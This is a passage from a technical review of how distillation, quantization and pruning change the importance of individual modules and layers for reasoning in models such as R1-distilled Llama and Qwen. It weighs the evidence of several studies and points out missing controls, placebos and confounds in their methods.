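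A later experiment further supports the view that distillation adds something new. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built hybrids in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model only influences when a behaviour should occur. Wherever the two models predict different next tokens, the hybrid uses the reasoning model's activations to choose a behaviour and adds a steering vector for it to the base model. If the base model already has the necessary abilities, the hybrid should score almost as well as the reasoning model. On mathematics problems, the hybrids closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models for four models trained with reinforcement learning, compared with 11% for four distilled R1 models.

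The vectors closed essentially none of the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled student. On grade-school problems, the base model scored 45.6%, the hybrid 44.0% and the student 94.3%. Venhoff and colleagues infer that distillation installs new reasoning mechanisms, but acknowledge that their method of finding vectors may have failed on the distilled models. Their result fits Zhang and colleagues' view that distillation changed the Llama model substantially. It doesn't show where the change occurred, because they added every vector at one point, a little over a third of the way through the network.

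*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to testing where reasoning is located. It reports that replacing the output projection in single layers of Llama-3.1 with the distilled model's version slightly raised accuracy on grade-school problems, with the gains coming from the middle layers.

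## Tracking importance before and after quantization and pruning

Researchers can also use importance shift to compare a reasoning model with its compressed version. Zhang and colleagues did this for quantization and pruning and concluded that current methods "overly compress" the modules of the final layer and the MLP gate projections. The quantization methods they examined give every module the same number of bits, so their claim is that this harms these modules more than the rest. Their evidence is a set of importance-shift maps and one experiment in which they restored some of the weights.

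### From scores to shares

If I_m is module m's raw score for one behaviour, its relative importance is

R_m = I_m / Σₖ I_k

where the sum runs over all modules, and its importance shift is

ΔR_m = R_m(compressed) − R_m(original)

Dividing each module's score by the total removes differences in overall scale, which is useful because compression may make gradients larger or smaller throughout the model. If compression doubled three modules' scores from 6, 3 and 1 to 12, 6 and 2, their shares would stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The maps therefore do not show damage that scales every module's score by the same factor.

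The shares add up to one in both models, so the total decrease always equals the total increase. Zhang and colleagues show only the decreases on their main maps and set the increases to zero. Their reasons are that increases merely offset decreases elsewhere, and that imperfect compression tends to preserve or harm important modules rather than improve them. On this view, a decrease is evidence of a weakness in the compression method, while an increase only confirms that the method is working well.

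Both reasons are doubtful. The first applies equally to decreases, since a decrease may merely offset an increase elsewhere. The second assumes that a higher score means a healthier module, but the score measures sensitivity, which damage can increase. In the earlier example, L = (a − 2)², the first-order score |a · L′(a)| is zero at a = 2. If rounding moves a to 1.5, the gradient becomes −1 and the score rises to 1.5. A map showing only decreases would omit this rise, even though the damage caused it.

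Zhang and colleagues also mapped the increases alone and the net change for the 4-bit AWQ version of the Llama student. The net-change maps look much like the maps of decreases, and only a few modules stand out for their gains. They take this as a sign of a significant shortcoming in current quantization, because most of the visible change is loss. But since total gains equal total losses, the resemblance shows only that a few modules account for most of the loss while many share the gain. It does not show which raw scores changed.

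### The maps

In the Llama student, 4-bit AWQ lowered the gate projections' share of importance in roughly layers 9 to 23. The largest decreases were in the final layer, where most modules lost share. The final layer's up projection, the highest-scoring module before compression, mostly kept its share for uncertainty estimation and example testing but lost share for backtracking and adding knowledge. In the 7-billion-weight Qwen student, gate projections lost share mainly in layers 1 to 10. The final layer's up projection lost share for all four behaviours, and its key projection lost share for two.

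For pruning, Zhang and colleagues used AlphaPruning, which sets a separate sparsity for each layer. They started at 50% sparsity and settled on 30%, where the model still reasoned well. The table shows their findings alongside average accuracy on AIME 2024, FOLIO and Temporal Sequences.

| Compressed model | Gate projections losing share | Final layer | Average accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
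| Llama-8B, 4-bit AWQ | layers 9 to 23 | most modules lose share | 65.2, 66.6 |
| Llama-8B, 4-bit GPTQ | middle layers | similar to AWQ | 65.2, 58.1 |
| Llama-8B, AlphaPruning at 30% | similar to AWQ | similar to AWQ | 65.2, 64.1 |
| Qwen-7B, 4-bit AWQ | layers 1 to 10 | up projection loses share, key projection for two behaviours | 66.8, 65.7 |
| DistilGPT-OSS-qwen3-4B, 4-bit GPTQ | a few, for backtracking and uncertainty estimation | most of the largest losses | 71.1, 63.2 |

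Zhang and colleagues take the similarity of the maps as evidence that their finding generalises across compression methods. But the similarity may instead mean that the maps don't show where compression damaged reasoning. GPTQ lowered the Llama student's average accuracy by 7.1 points, while AWQ did not lower it, so maps that showed the damage should have differed noticeably between the two versions. Zhang and colleagues judge the similarity by eye and give no figure for how closely the maps match.

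Compression might change how a model reasons without changing its score. For example, a model could backtrack less often and still reach the same answers. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of image classifiers, found that 8-bit quantization changed which parts of a picture one network relied on, even where accuracy changed little. The AWQ map could therefore reflect a real internal change. It would then be a poor guide to where accuracy was lost, because on average the AWQ version had lost none.

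Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, tested whether a change in a model's internal activity predicts a loss of accuracy. They quantized nine open models to 4 bits, ran each on 22 tasks, and measured how much quantization altered the pattern of activity across attention heads on each task. Tasks with larger changes lost more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.38. But the correlation fell to 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, when they controlled for the model and the type of task. They did not measure importance shift, and their tasks do not require long reasoning traces. Still, the result shows that an internal change can easily seem to explain a loss of accuracy when both depend on the type of task.

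### When an unchanged module loses share

Shares have another weakness. Suppose a model has three modules, and compression changes the raw score of only one of them.

| Module | Raw score before | Raw score after | Share before | Share after | Map of decreases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | blank |

The map flags A and B, which did not change, but not C, which did, so an engineer who followed it would protect the wrong modules.

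The size of the error follows a simple rule. If a module's raw score stays the same while the total over all modules goes from T to T′, its shift is

ΔR_m = −R_m (1 − T/T′)

In the example, the total rises from 10 to 15, so A and B each lose a third of their share. An unchanged module's loss is proportional to its original share, so the largest false decreases appear in the modules that scored highest before compression. If the total in a model with 224 modules rises by a quarter, an unchanged module with a 5% share drops to 4%, losing one percentage point, while one with the average share, about 0.45%, loses only 0.09 of a point. On a map with a single colour scale, only the first loss would stand out.

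This matters for the final layer, because several of its modules had among the highest scores in the Llama student before compression. They could dominate a map of decreases even if their raw scores had not changed. Chance can also produce apparent decreases. The scores depend on a limited sample of outputs and on GPT-4o's tags, so a module that ranks first in one measurement probably has a score inflated by chance, and will tend to score lower when researchers measure it again.

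Neither effect explains the whole pattern. A general rise in the other scores should have lowered the final up projection's share for all four behaviours, but under AWQ that share barely changed for two of them. The losses in the middle-layer gate projections would also need another explanation, unless those modules had large shares to begin with. Comparing the compressed model's raw scores with its shares would show how much of each decrease is real.

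Other tools for comparing models have similar problems. A crosscoder learns a common set of features for two models and is used to identify features that only one of them has. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), one way of penalising features in training encourages the crosscoder to find these exclusive features, and a small change to the penalty made them disappear in one experiment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that such tools cannot yet distinguish a feature that training introduced from an old one that the model now represents in a different direction.

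Researchers can check for spurious differences with a null test, which applies the tool where no real difference exists. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) includes such a test and reports that its method produced none. For importance shift, researchers would collect two separate sets of outputs from the same uncompressed model, tag and score both, and map the shift between them. Any decreases on that map would be measurement noise, so a compressed model's decreases would have to be clearly larger to count as an effect of compression.

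### Scores from different text

The two models in a comparison may also have been scored on different text. Zhang and colleagues avoided a heavily pruned model because its outputs were mostly gibberish, which would be meaningless to tag and interpret. This implies that they scored each compressed model on its own outputs. If so, a shift in importance between two models reflects both the changed weights and the different text.

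Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) compared the lengths of reasoning traces before and after quantization on six benchmarks in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*. For Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model with 4 billion weights, 4-bit AWQ lengthened the traces by 8.2% on average while accuracy rose by 0.7 points, and 4-bit GPTQ lengthened them by 12.0%. At 3 bits, the traces grew by 48.7% with GPTQ and 276.1% with AWQ. The longer traces contained more intermediate steps and more repetition.

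The Llama student can change in the same way. In *Reasoning-Aware Compression*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) found that a 4-bit version averaged 1,094 tokens on grade-school mathematics problems, up from 891 before quantization. The Qwen student's average barely changed, from 695 to 691. The study used a different 4-bit format from AWQ and GPTQ, so its figures only suggest how large the difference in Zhang and colleagues' text might be.

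Repetition could affect the scores because repeated text is easy to predict, so the loss on it is low and the gradients are likely to be small. There is little reason to expect the gradients to shrink by the same factor in every module, which would leave the shares unchanged. The final layer is closest to the output, so repeated wording may affect its gradients differently from those of a gate projection in layer 12. Longer traces also change the average over all text, which is used to compute every score.

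Researchers could separate the two effects by scoring both models on both sets of traces. Any change in the original model's scores when it processes the compressed model's traces comes from the text, while any difference between the two models' scores on the same traces comes from the weights. Using a common set of traces, as Ward and colleagues did, would be even easier here because a model and its 4-bit copy usually write similar text, so neither would be processing passages very unlike its own.

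### Restoring two per cent of the weights

To test the maps, Zhang and colleagues quantized the Llama student to 3 bits with AWQ. They then restored the original 16-bit weights in the final layer's gate, up and down projections, which together hold 2.2% of the model's weights.

| Version of R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal | Average | MuSiQue (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 42.2 | 71.9 | 81.5 | 65.2 | 4.4 |
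| 3-bit AWQ | 10.0 | 59.6 | 68.4 | 46.0 | 3.5 |
| 3-bit AWQ, final-layer MLP in 16 bits | 16.7 | 67.0 | 74.0 | 52.57 | 3.6 |

Average accuracy rose by 6.57 points, to 4.77 points above the best ordinary 3-bit version tested. The gain does not depend on AIME, where it was two problems out of 30. On the two larger tests, the model gave about 29 more correct answers out of 453. That increase is roughly twice the standard error expected from independent single runs, so the improvement is probably real, although its size is uncertain.

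Restoring the weights recovered only about a third of the 19.2 points lost to quantization, though Twagirayezu and Mitra cite the experiment as a sign that quantization damage is highly localised. Storing 2.2% of the weights in 16 bits instead of 3 also adds 0.022 × 13, or about 0.29 bits per weight on average, which makes a 3-bit model almost 10% larger.

The experiment lacks a control that restores the same number of weights somewhere else. Every layer of the Llama student has an MLP of the same size, so any of the other 31 could have served as a comparison. If the damage were spread evenly over the layers, restoring one MLP would return about half a point. Restoring weights in the final layer clearly returned more than that. But some layers may always matter much more than the average, and Zhang and colleagues do not show that the final layer is the best choice or even an unusually good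 one.

Hu and Ramachandran ran this kind of comparison on their nine models by rounding each to 4 bits with plain round-to-nearest, raising one layer at a time to 8 bits, and measuring how much of the lost accuracy returned. In Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the student's base model, raising the second layer alone recovered 43.7% of the loss. Activation patching, which runs the replacements that attribution patching estimates, had identified the MLPs of the first and last layers as important, but raising those two layers together recovered only 2.2%. In Mistral-7B, however, raising the last layer recovered 50.9%, more than any other single layer.

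The damage was mostly spread across many layers. On average, Hu and Ramachandran had to restore about half of the layers to recover 75% of the loss, even when they started with the layers that helped most. Qwen3-8B was the exception, because restoring three layers recovered essentially all of the loss.

These results don't refute Zhang and colleagues, because Hu and Ramachandran used cruder rounding, a different number of bits and tasks without long reasoning traces. The contrast between the two Llama models could even support the idea that distillation made the final layer more important, since restoring that layer helped the reasoning model a good deal but the conventional model only a little. Testing this would require running the same layer-by-layer comparison on both models. Until then, a large gain from restoring one layer is weak evidence that the shift maps identified the right one.

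Direct measurements on the R1 students are less consistent. Twagirayezu and Mitra quantized each module separately to 4 bits and measured the drop in accuracy on 30 problems. On grade-school mathematics, the worst modules in the Llama student were an up projection in layer 20 and attention projections in layers 16, 26 and 28. Quantizing any one of these lowered accuracy by 13.3 points. In the Qwen student, the worst were a value projection in layer 23 and a query projection in layer 16. The rankings were different on other tasks.

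These rankings are too noisy to replace the maps. A drop of 13.3 points amounts to four problems, and the largest of about 200 such drops will be partly due to chance. Quantizing the whole Llama student to 4 bits lowered its score by only 6.3 points on a separate set of grade-school problems, less than the apparent drop from quantizing one of those modules. On FOLIO, the uncompressed Llama student scored 32.5% in the paper's tests, no better than guessing among three answers, so the absence of vulnerable modules there means little.

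The restoration experiment also cannot separate the effect of importance shift from that of original importance. The final layer's MLP already scored highly before compression, so an engineer with no shift map would have chosen it too. A better test would restore modules that lost a large share of importance despite a modest original score, and compare them with high-scoring modules that kept theirs. The gate projections in layers 9 to 23, which Zhang and colleagues did not restore, would be natural candidates.

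*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) does use suitable controls, though for a related problem. It compared restoring the internal features that quantization had damaged most with restoring the same number of random features or of the least damaged ones. Restoring the most damaged features worked best at every number tried, the kind of result that would justify trusting a damage score.

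### Standards for explaining a change

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that explaining two models separately and subtracting the results does not explain why their behaviour differs. They propose ten requirements for explaining a change and illustrate them with a small Qwen model that they fine-tuned on harmful medical advice.

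After the fine-tuning, the model recommended urgent care in 10.8% of urgent cases, down from 29.0%. To check whether fine-tuning in general caused the drop, they trained a placebo model in the same way on correct medical advice, and its rate did not fall. They then found the layer where the original and harmful models' activations differed most, the third from last, and copied the original model's activations there into the harmful model as it generated text. This raised the harmful model's rate to 22.6%. Doing the same at an early layer did not help, and copying the harmful model's activations into the original lowered the original's rate to 10.8%. These tests are much stronger evidence linking the layer to the change in behaviour than a comparison of activations would be.

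Importance shift meets some of the ten requirements:

| Requirement | How importance shift in Zhang and colleagues' study compares |
|---|---|
| Measure both models under matched conditions | Same formula and tagging instructions, but probably different text |
| Locate the change in the model | Met, down to single modules |
| Link it to a change in behaviour | Weak, since versions with very different losses have similar maps |
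| Show that it is stable | Similar patterns across models and methods, but no repeated maps of the same model |
| Rule out generic change with a placebo | Missing |
| Test it by intervening | Partly met by restoring the final layer's MLP, without an off-target control |
| Identify something engineers can use | Met, at a cost in memory |
| Find when the change begins | Missing, though maps at several bit widths could provide it |
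| Make data and methods traceable | Largely met, with public code |
| Match claims to the evidence | Uneven, since "overly compress" is a causal claim drawn mainly from maps |

The requirements are a proposal, and few existing studies would meet all ten. The missing placebo seems the most serious gap here, and it would be easy to fill. Hu and Ramachandran found that 8-bit models performed almost exactly like the originals, so an 8-bit version could serve as a placebo that changes the weights without noticeably harming the model. If its map also showed losses in the final layer and the gate projections, those losses could not be a sign of damaged reasoning. The 4-bit AWQ version of the Llama student is already close to such a placebo, and its map shows these losses.

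Ciaperoni and colleagues also encountered a misleading result in the final layer when they repeated their experiment on three larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B. The activations before and after fine-tuning always differed most in that layer. They regarded this location as uninformative, because copying the original model's last-layer activations reproduces its outputs. A few very large activation values also dominated the comparison. Once they put all values on the same scale, the largest difference in Llama-3.1-8B moved to layer 13 of 32, although it stayed in the last layer of the 14-billion-weight Qwen model. Their measure compares activations and does not use gradients, so the correction does not directly apply to importance shift. But Zhang and colleagues' scores also grow with the size of a module's activations, and a similar rescaling would show how much of the final layer's loss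 depends on a few large values.

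## Comparing a reasoning model with its base: the output projection hypothesis

Importance scores depend on the text used to compute them, but comparing the weights directly avoids this problem. The base models of DeepSeek's distilled students are public and have the same architecture as the students, so researchers can subtract one model's weights from the other's or move modules between them. Shao and Wu (2025) did both in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* They hypothesise that attention's output projection is "the single or at least the most important module" for reasoning, and conjecture that the other modules mainly handle conversation. Their evidence comes from measuring how much each module's weights changed in training, transplanting modules, training only some modules, and disabling modules.

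### How far each module moved

For each module, Shao and Wu computed the distance between the base model's weights W_A and the student's weights W_B:

‖W_B − W_A‖

The distance a module moved is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between its individual weights in the base model and the student. Output projections moved furthest in the students with 7, 8, 14, 32 and 70 billion weights, and in the 14 and 32 billion students they moved at least twice as far as any other type of module. In the smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, they came second to one of the MLP modules. The result is more striking because the measure tends to be higher for larger matrices, and output projections are fairly small. In Llama-3.1-8B, an up projection has 3.5 times as many weights as an output projection.

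A separate analysis confirms that the output projection is unusual and shows that much of its change is a nearly uniform increase in scale. In *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, He and Cao (2025) computed each matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches its inputs along its main directions. In four R1 students, the output projections' singular values were 1.36 to 1.41 times those of the base model, with nearly the same ratio in every layer. For the other six modules, the ratio was between 0.95 and 1.00. No module stood out this way in conventional instruction-tuned versions of the same base models.

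This scaling alone guarantees a large distance. A matrix's overall size ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, so it grows by the same factor as they do, and

‖W_B − W_A‖ ≥ ‖W_B‖ − ‖W_A‖ ≈ 0.4 ‖W_A‖

The output projection must therefore have moved by about 40% of its original size, even if training only changed its scale. Multiplying O by 1.4 in the attention formula makes everything that attention adds to the residual stream 40% larger and leaves its direction unchanged. Much of the output projection's lead could therefore come from this increase in scale, without any new content in the weights.

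Scaling probably explains only part of the change. Shao and Wu also divided each weight's change by its original value. These relative changes formed a single peak around zero for the other modules but two peaks for the output projection, where uniform scaling would have produced one peak at 0.4.

He and Cao suggest that the scaling makes the model more confident in a few tokens and less likely to end its trace, which would explain longer reasoning, but they did not test this directly. They also rebuilt the students with the base model's singular values, multiplied by 1.4 in the output projections and unchanged in the other modules. Accuracy mostly stayed about the same or improved, which shows that finer adjustments to the singular values matter little. But every rebuilt model kept the factor of 1.4, so the experiment does not show how well a student would reason without it.

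Both studies found this pattern in R1 students, which all come from DeepSeek, so it may reflect that company's training recipe and not reasoning in general. Other models show less concentrated changes. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that further training changed about 98% of the weights in every version of Qwen3-14B it examined. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) compares a model's activations before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning with tools. MLP outputs changed slightly more than attention outputs, and the changes grew smoothly with depth. However, the paper's similarity measure ignores uniform scaling, so it would have missed the kind of change that He and Cao found.

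### Transplanting modules

Weight distance shows where training changed the model, but not what the changes do. Shao and Wu therefore copied modules from the smallest model distilled from R1 into its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, without further training.

| Modules copied from the student | AIME 2024 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.7 | 2,421 |
| Output projections | 20.0 | 5,418 |
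| Query, key and value projections | 0.0 | 2,058 |
| All MLP modules | 0.0 | 15,532 |
| Everything (the student) | 23.3 | 11,892 |

The base model scored close to the student when given the student's output projections. This is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis, since a module that stores an ability should transfer some of it to a matching model. But the gain is only four problems out of 30, which could be due to chance, and the drop from two problems to none with the other transplants means very little.

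The MLP transplant broke the model, which repeated phrases such as "walking speeds increase" instead of solving the problem. The MLP modules may still matter for reasoning. They contain most of a model's weights and developed alongside the student's attention modules, so they may not work with the base model's. An output projection that differs from the original mainly in scale would be more compatible with the base model.

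At 7 billion weights, the output projection transplant no longer brought a notable gain, though it did no harm and still made the answers longer. Shao and Wu attribute the failure to a mismatch in the normalisation weights, which control the rescaling step before each block. But copying those weights as well did not help, so they suggest that the remaining modules were incompatible with them. This may be right, but one could defend the hypothesis against almost any failed transplant in this way.

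The results of the first two tests also conflict. The transplant worked in the 1.5-billion-weight model, where an MLP module had changed most, but failed in the 7-billion-weight model, where the output projections had. The 7-billion-weight result also suggests that transplanting output projections can make a model write more without helping it solve more problems. A simple control would be to multiply the base model's own output projections by about 1.4 and run AIME again. If the score rose as much as it did after the transplant, the gain would come from larger attention outputs. He and Cao propose this scaling as a starting point for faster reasoning training, but have not tried it.

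Larger transplants can succeed in larger models. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied six sets of models from three families, with 3 to 14 billion weights. For each set, they picked the span of neighbouring layers where reasoning training had most changed how activations in different layers related to one another. They copied every module in that span, which made up 15 to 35% of the layers, from the reasoning model into an instruction-tuned model. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by 4.2 points on average, although it fell slightly in two of the six models.

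Lee and colleagues also tested whether weight change shows which layers to copy. Across layers, weight change had essentially no correlation with their activation measure (median −0.014). When they placed equally wide transplants where the weights had changed most, average accuracy was lower than with their own spans in all 18 comparisons across models and tests. This undermines the assumption behind Shao and Wu's first test, that the weights that changed most matter most for reasoning. The result does not directly concern the output projection, because Lee and colleagues compared layers rather than types of module.

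### Training only some modules

To test larger models without transplants, Shao and Wu trained the 14- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces with some modules frozen. In every run they trained the small normalisation weights, the embeddings and the output head, which turns the final state into token probabilities. Training did not converge when the embeddings and output head were frozen.

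| Model | Modules trained as well | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | Untrained model | 16.7 | 83.6 | 48.5 |
| | None | 20.0 | 75.6 | 44.4 |
| | Output projections | 36.7 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
| | All attention modules | 30.0 | 88.6 | 52.5 |
| | All modules | 36.7 | 90.6 | 59.1 |
| 14B | Untrained model | 13.3 | 81.0 | 44.9 |
| | None | 13.3 | 72.2 | 41.4 |
| | Output projections | 26.6 | 84.8 | 48.5 |
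| | All attention modules | 23.3 | 85.4 | 49.0 |
| | All modules | 26.6 | 87.2 | 53.0 |

The output projections make up only about 5% of the model's 32 billion weights. Training them alone matched full training on AIME, and each step ran more than three times as fast.

Training only the output projections matches full training less closely on the larger tests. Full training scored higher on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond at both model sizes. On GPQA Diamond, it raised the larger model's score by 10.6 points, about three times the gain from training the output projections. The tie on AIME is based on 11 correct answers for each version.

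Shao and Wu also did not run the most important comparison for testing the hypothesis, which is to train the MLP modules, or an equal number of weights elsewhere, while keeping the output projections frozen. Their results show that changing the output projections is enough for much of the improvement, but not whether changing other weights would have worked as well.

*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a closer version of this comparison. It uses low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a module while its original weights stay frozen. On Llama-3.1-8B, adapters on the attention modules did worse than adapters on the MLP modules, even with about the same number of trainable weights. Attention adapters also did worse in training on reasoning traces and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Using both was no better than using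 MLP adapters alone.

This is a serious problem for the strong form of the hypothesis, because MLP adapters leave the output projection unchanged, including its scale. The comparison on reasoning traces measured prediction loss, not accuracy, but the reinforcement learning experiment rewarded correct answers. Evidently, a model can learn to reason better without changing its output projections. The two studies are compatible if several parts of a network can learn much the same thing. In that case, success in training one part is weak evidence of where training put the ability in another model.

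### Disabling modules

In the fourth test, Shao and Wu graded how well Qwen2.5-32B could converse after they disabled one type of module at a time in layers 5 to 30 of its 64 layers. They disabled modules by setting their weights to zero or replacing them with random numbers. They avoided the first and last layers because damage there always produced nonsense. The grades ran from I, meaningless tokens, to IV, correct reasoning. At level III, the model converses sensibly but fails on difficult problems.

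| Disabled modules | Weights set to zero | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Query or key projections | I | I |
| Value projections | III | II |
| Output projections | III | III |
| Up, gate or down projections | I | I |

They infer from this that conversation depends on the MLP, query and key modules but hardly on the output projection. They describe this evidence as weaker than the evidence from their other tests. The table gives grades for one conversation, but they observed similar patterns in others.

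The inference has a deeper problem, which follows from the attention formula. Everything that attention adds to the residual stream passes through O, so if O is zero, the query, key and value projections in that layer have no effect. If conversation needed the query and key projections in layers 5 to 30, disabling the output projections there would have destroyed it too, but the model could still converse.

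A better explanation is that some kinds of damage are worse than others. Setting V to zero stops attention from adding anything to the stream, just as setting O to zero does, and the two have the same grade. Setting Q or K to zero makes all the relevance numbers equal, so each token receives an unweighted average of all the tokens before it, and attention adds this average to the stream in 26 layers. The model can apparently hold a conversation with no attention in those layers, but not when attention there weights all earlier tokens equally.

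Shao and Wu also ran this test on a conventional model but did not report mathematics scores for the damaged versions. The proposed division of labour requires the output projection to matter much more for reasoning than for conversation, but the test measured only conversation.

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) measured how disabling attention heads in reasoning models affects accuracy in mathematics. They used gradient estimates to find heads that were active in R1 students but not in their base models, then set the outputs of about five to ten of these heads to zero. Each head feeds its own rows of the output projection, so this has the same effect as setting those rows to zero. In the 1.5-billion-weight student, accuracy fell from 30.0 to 26.6 on AIME 2024 and from 26.6 to 16.6 on AIME 2025. In the 7-billion-weight student, it rose from 40.0 to 53.3 on AIME 2024 and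 from 43.3 to 46.6 on AIME 2025.

The difference between the two sizes resembles the transplant results, where the output projections helped only the smaller model. But these differences, at most four problems per test, could again be due to chance. Disabling heads associated with trivia questions had a much clearer effect on the smaller student, reducing its score to zero on all four tests Park and colleagues used. Those heads are evidently essential to the model's general functioning, but if the model had been tested only on mathematics, they would have looked like the most important reasoning heads.

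### Why two studies can favour different modules

Shao and Wu point to the output projection, while Zhang and colleagues score the final layer's up projection highest. Both studies examined Llama-3.1-8B and its R1-distilled version, so the disagreement comes largely from what they measured. Shao and Wu measured how much training changed the weights, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimated how sensitive the loss on reasoning passages is to a module's output.

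These quantities can rank the same modules in opposite orders. For example, training might move the output projection by 10 units in a direction where each unit changes the loss by 0.1, and the up projection by 2 units in a direction where each unit changes it by 1. The output projection then moves farther but changes the loss by only 1, compared with 2 for the up projection.

| Module | Distance moved | Change in loss per unit | Estimated effect on loss |
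|---|---|---|---|
| Output projection | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Up projection | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The output projection ranks first by distance, and the up projection ranks first by sensitivity. Both measurements are correct, but a change's contribution to the student's reasoning depends on their product, so neither measurement alone is enough to determine which change contributed more.

Shao and Wu drew their conclusions about a type of module across the whole network, while Zhang and colleagues ranked individual matrices. A type of module could matter a great deal in total even if none of its 32 matrices stood out individually. This would fit the earlier finding that transplanting single output projections into Llama-3.1 brought only slight gains.

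The measures even seem to move in opposite directions during distillation. In Zhang and colleagues' scores for uncertainty estimation, the final layer's output projection ranked above the up projection before distillation and below it afterward, even though the same training changed the output projections most. This would be puzzling if both measures tracked where the model stores its reasoning.

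Neither study fairly tested the other's candidate. Zhang and colleagues did not round any output projection in their single-module experiment. Shao and Wu transplanted the up projections only together with the gate and down projections, and disabled them separately only in the conversation test. Researchers could start by multiplying each weight's actual change by the gradient of the loss on reasoning passages and adding up the products for each module, which would combine both kinds of evidence. The estimate would be unreliable for a change as large as the output projection's, so they would need to check it by restoring the original weights.

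### Pruning the MLP to protect reasoning

The belief that attention does most of the reasoning already influences how engineers compress models. In *Gradually Compacting Large Language Models for Reasoning Like a Boiling Frog*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cite this belief from earlier research as one reason to prune neurons in the MLP blocks instead of attention. The choice is also practical, because the MLP blocks contain more weights and all attention heads must stay the same size, which makes it awkward to remove part of one.

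An MLP neuron here is one entry of the wide vector inside the MLP block, together with its input and output weights. Zhao and colleagues run worked mathematics solutions through the model and delete neurons whose activation stays below a threshold. They also delete whole layers that barely change the residual stream. They prune in small rounds, and after each round they retrain the model on worked solutions or with reinforcement learning. This method shrank three conventional models with 7 to 9 billion weights to about 5 billion.

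| Model | Version | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Minerva Math | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Original | 54.7 | 16.0 | 14.6 |
| | Pruned in one step, then retrained | 44.6 | 14.2 | 14.7 |
| | Pruned gradually | 52.5 | 18.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemma2-9B | Original | 70.0 | 29.1 | 26.9 |
| | Pruned in one step, then retrained | 58.7 | 18.9 | 18.2 |
| | Pruned gradually | 70.6 | 26.4 | 26.2 |
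| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61.0 |
| | Pruned in one step, then retrained | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Pruned gradually | 84.9 | 24.1 | 61.2 |

Gradual pruning clearly works better than pruning in one step, especially for Qwen, which Zhao and colleagues retrained with reinforcement learning. But the comparison with the original models is too favourable to the pruned ones, because the originals did not receive the extra mathematics training. Gemma's score on grade-school problems rose to 77.6 in the early rounds and then fell back to 70.6, so pruning probably lowered it by at least 7 points compared with what the same training could achieve in a larger model.

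These results show that many MLP neurons are unnecessary for these tests if the model is retrained after they are removed. They do not show that reasoning lies in attention, because Zhao and colleagues did not prune an equal number of attention weights for comparison, and the whole layers they deleted included attention.

Zhao and colleagues shrank Llama3-8B by removing its last two layers, including the final layer's up projection, and about half the MLP neurons in each remaining layer. After retraining, the model still solved nearly as many grade-school problems as before. This does not contradict Zhang and colleagues, because the model was not a distilled reasoning model, and they found no special role for the final up projection in the base Llama model they scored. But if a model can recover its accuracy after losing its final layers, the importance of a particular matrix in those layers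 may depend on how the model was last trained.

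## Deleting one layer at a time: critical layers for mathematics

Removing part of a model and testing what it can still do is a more direct measure of that part's importance than gradient scores, which only predict the effect of removal, or weight distances, which only show where training changed the model. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, removed whole layers from models that had received four kinds of training. They concluded that the layers that matter for mathematics are fixed before reasoning training begins. This appears to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who concluded that distillation created the pattern of importance in the Llama student.

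### How a model runs with a layer missing

To remove a layer, Nepal and colleagues set all seven of its weight matrices to zero, along with any biases (constants added to a matrix's output). With O = 0, attention adds nothing to the residual stream, and with D = 0, neither does the MLP. The two formulas for a layer then reduce to

x″ = x′ = x

Zeroing a layer passes the residual stream to the next layer unchanged, so the model loses only what the zeroed layer would have added. In a network without a residual stream, a layer of zeros would erase everything computed before it.

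Deleting a layer gives the later layers input unlike anything they saw in training. Accuracy can therefore drop because the deleted layer did something essential, or because the later layers work poorly without its usual output. Either way, the test shows only whether the rest of the model can work without the layer, not whether the layer stores an ability.

### The same layers in all four versions

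Nepal and colleagues tested four versions each of an 8-billion-weight Llama model and a 7-billion-weight Qwen model.

| Training | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
| Instruction tuning | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Distillation from R1 | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
| Reinforcement learning | Llama-3.1-8B-SimpleRL-Zoo | Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B |

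Each layer was removed in turn, and the model was tested without it on 1,000 grade-school problems from GSM8K, the 500 harder problems of MATH500, and 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA.

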